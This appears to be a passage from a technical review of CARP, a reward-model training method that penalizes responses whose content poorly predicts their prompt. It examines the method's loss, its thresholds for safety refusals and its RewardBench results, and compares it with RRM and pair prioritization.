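Lu and colleagues reason that if a response answers its prompt, we should be able to guess the prompt from the response. For example, a lentil soup recipe suggests that someone asked for one. Their method, CARP, trains a decoder to predict the prompt's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, rather than the prompt's text.

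To train the decoder, they took 20,000 prompts with one response each and had three large language models write another response to every prompt. Each response then went through Llama-3-8B and a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts the model's internal state into a long list of features, most of them zero. The decoder uses the 192 strongest features, $u(y)$, to predict the embedding $e(x)$, which is Llama's internal state at the end of the prompt. The prediction is a linear formula, and its squared error is the alignment score:

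$$s(x,y) = \lVert L\,u(y) + b - e(x) \rVert^2.$$

Despite its name, a lower alignment score means a better fit. $L$ and $b$ are the values that minimize the average error on the training responses.

The four responses to each prompt differ in style but answer the same request, so the decoder should learn to use what they have in common. Lu and colleagues support this with a theorem that bounds how much artifacts can affect the prediction. The theorem assumes that artifacts are independent of the prompt, but they often aren't. For example, recipes tend to have numbered steps, and programming answers tend to have code blocks. The bound also includes a term that grows with the size of the artifacts and doesn't shrink with more training data, so it doesn't guarantee that the decoder ignores a strong artifact in a new response.

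### What the decoder can tell apart

Lu and colleagues tested the decoder on 300 preference pairs, with 100 each from helpful chat, mathematics and safety. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each chosen response to be longer or more sycophantic without changing its factual content. The table shows how often the decoder gave the chosen response the lower error, in percent:

| Decoder training | Chosen against its rewrite | Chosen against rejected |
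|---|---|---|
| 20,000 prompts, one response each | 79.3 | 48.3 |
| 80,000 prompts, one response each | 83.3 | 48.7 |
| 20,000 prompts, four responses each | 87.7 | 48.7 |

Several responses to the same prompt helped more than the same number of responses to different prompts. A decoder that used the response's ordinary embedding instead of the sparse features picked the original only 74.7% of the time, so the sparse features also mattered. But one model wrote all the rewrites, so the decoder may partly have responded to that model's style. A neutral paraphrase by GPT-4o-mini would have been a useful control.

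The last column shows that topical fit and human preference are nearly unrelated in ordinary pairs, where both responses are usually on topic. In mathematics, the decoder gave the chosen response the lower error only 47% of the time. An incorrect solution can still reveal the problem's topic, as when it gives the wrong number of pencils.

Lu and colleagues regard a result near 50% as desirable because it suggests the decoder adds information the preference labels lack. That is reasonable, but such a result also means the alignment score can't replace those labels. The score would mainly help when a response drifts from the request or surrounds a good answer with flattery and padding.

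### Why the loss has a plus sign

CARP adds the difference between the two alignment scores to the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) + k\,[s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l)]\big).$$

The plus sign is correct, even though it seems to favor a poor fit: a large error on the chosen response makes the expression in parentheses larger and the loss smaller. Training can change only the rewards, not the errors, so the rewards have to compensate for differences in error.

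Suppose ordinary training would give the chosen response a lead of 1 point. If that response also fits the prompt better, the added term is negative, say −0.5, and the reward model needs a lead of 1.5 to reach the same loss. If the chosen response fits worse and the term is +0.5, a lead of 0.5 is enough. For a model flexible enough to fit any reward, Lu and colleagues prove that

$$r_{\text{CARP}}(x,y) = r_{\text{ordinary}}(x,y) - k\,s(x,y).$$

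A larger error therefore lowers the learned reward, as intended. The reward model doesn't need the decoder after training, and adding the term again when scoring new responses would cancel the correction.

In this formula, the ordinary reward keeps any bonus it had for length or bold type. CARP adds a penalty for poor fit, which can outweigh the bonus if the penalty is large enough.

The published settings make the penalty very large. For the 9-billion-parameter model, $k$ is 64,000. If the chosen response's error is 0.004 higher than the rejected one's, the added term is 256 points, so the loss is practically zero and the pair has almost no effect on training. If the error is 0.004 lower, the model must score the chosen response more than 256 points above the rejected one to make the loss small. Unless Lu and colleagues rescaled the errors first, the term works more like a filter that selects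 pairs in which the chosen response fits better than like a gentle correction.

### Refusals and the gain on RewardBench

Lu and colleagues switch off the added term when the chosen response's error exceeds the rejected one's by more than a threshold. They do this to protect safe refusals, which can look off topic. A threshold of 0.005 switched the term off for about 7% of the training pairs.

For the 2-billion-parameter model, accuracy on Safety depended heavily on this threshold. Accuracy was 65.7% at 1.0, which is so high that it rarely switches the term off, 79.1% at 0.005, and 78.0% at zero. By the formula, zero is the strictest setting, because it switches the term off whenever the chosen response fits worse, although Lu and colleagues describe it as having no threshold. A strict threshold clearly helps, but the difference between zero and 0.005 is only about eight test pairs.

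Even with the best setting, the model scored below the 83.2% that ordinary training reached. The threshold stops refusal pairs from losing their influence, but all the other pairs still train the model to give direct answers a higher reward, and it may do the same for harmful requests. The threshold also switches the term off when an annotator chose an off-topic response by mistake, because it can't distinguish that response from a refusal.

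On RewardBench as a whole, CARP raised the accuracy of the 9-billion-parameter model from 83.22% to 86.83%, about a point above RRM in the same study. These figures weight each category by its number of pairs:

| Training, 9B model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Plain average | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.37 | 63.37 | 89.73 | 82.88 | 83.09 | 83.22 |
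| CARP | 94.69 | 68.86 | 88.24 | 89.87 | 85.42 | 86.83 |

Reasoning accounts for about 3.4 of the 3.6 points gained in the weighted average. This is surprising, since the decoder couldn't distinguish chosen from rejected solutions in mathematics. Wu and colleagues found that correct and incorrect solutions in RewardBench differ in format, so part of the gain may come from style. Lu and colleagues also used RewardBench to choose $k$, which probably makes the gain somewhat larger than it would be on new data.

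A more direct test compared two long rewrites of the same response, one of which drifted off topic. The ordinary 9-billion-parameter model scored the on-topic version higher 50.0% of the time, and CARP did so 64.2% of the time. In best-of-8 sampling, CARP raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 48.3% to 49.9%, with responses about 3% shorter. These results suggest that CARP makes the reward more sensitive to the prompt but benefits a policy only slightly.

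### How they compare with mismatched pairs

The three methods need different things from a developer:

| Method | Extra training data | Extra models | Main extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM | 1.7 million comparisons | An ordinary reward model for filtering | Training on 3.4 times as many comparisons |
| Prioritizing | None | None | Scoring pairs under several prompts during training |
| CARP | 60,000 new responses for the decoder | Llama-3-8B, a sparse autoencoder and the decoder | Calculating an error for each training response |

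RRM is the only one of these methods that directly trains a reward model to reject a response written for a different prompt, such as a soup recipe given in answer to a tax question. But prioritizing and CARP also improved accuracy on Chat Hard, where many wrong responses answer a different instruction. Since mismatched pairs aren't necessary for a gain in this category, RRM's consistent improvement there is weaker evidence for its particular mechanism.

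CARP has an advantage with artifacts, such as padding, that raise the reward only when a response is on topic. RRM's ties and Mao and colleagues' estimates both rely on unrelated prompts, where this bias doesn't appear. CARP compares each response with its own prompt, so it can penalize a padded answer to a tax question. In helpful chat, its decoder preferred the original response to a padded or flattering rewrite 86% of the time. But CARP may not detect a near miss, such as a lentil soup with cream for someone who asked for one without dairy, if requests for the two soups have similar embeddings. Lu and colleagues didn't test such cases.

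The methods also differ in how they treat qualities that are good under any prompt. RRM's ties train a model to ignore the difference between a safe refusal and dangerous instructions when the prompt is unrelated. CARP can penalize the refusal even under the harmful prompt it was written for. Prioritizing is the least intrusive, because it never reverses a label or turns it into a tie. It raised Safety accuracy by 14 points with Llama and 9 with Mistral. But it may deprioritize safety pairs too early if the model already prefers the refusal under most prompts but not yet strongly enough under the harmful one.

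Neither alternative works in every setting. Mao and colleagues restrict their method to models that score each response separately. The order of the responses can affect a pairwise model's preference, and the implicit rewards of DPO models can be unstable when the prompt and response don't belong together. Lu and colleagues trained and tested CARP mainly on single prompts and responses. In a longer conversation, the last message may be only "Make it shorter", and a decoder would have to recover the request from several earlier turns.
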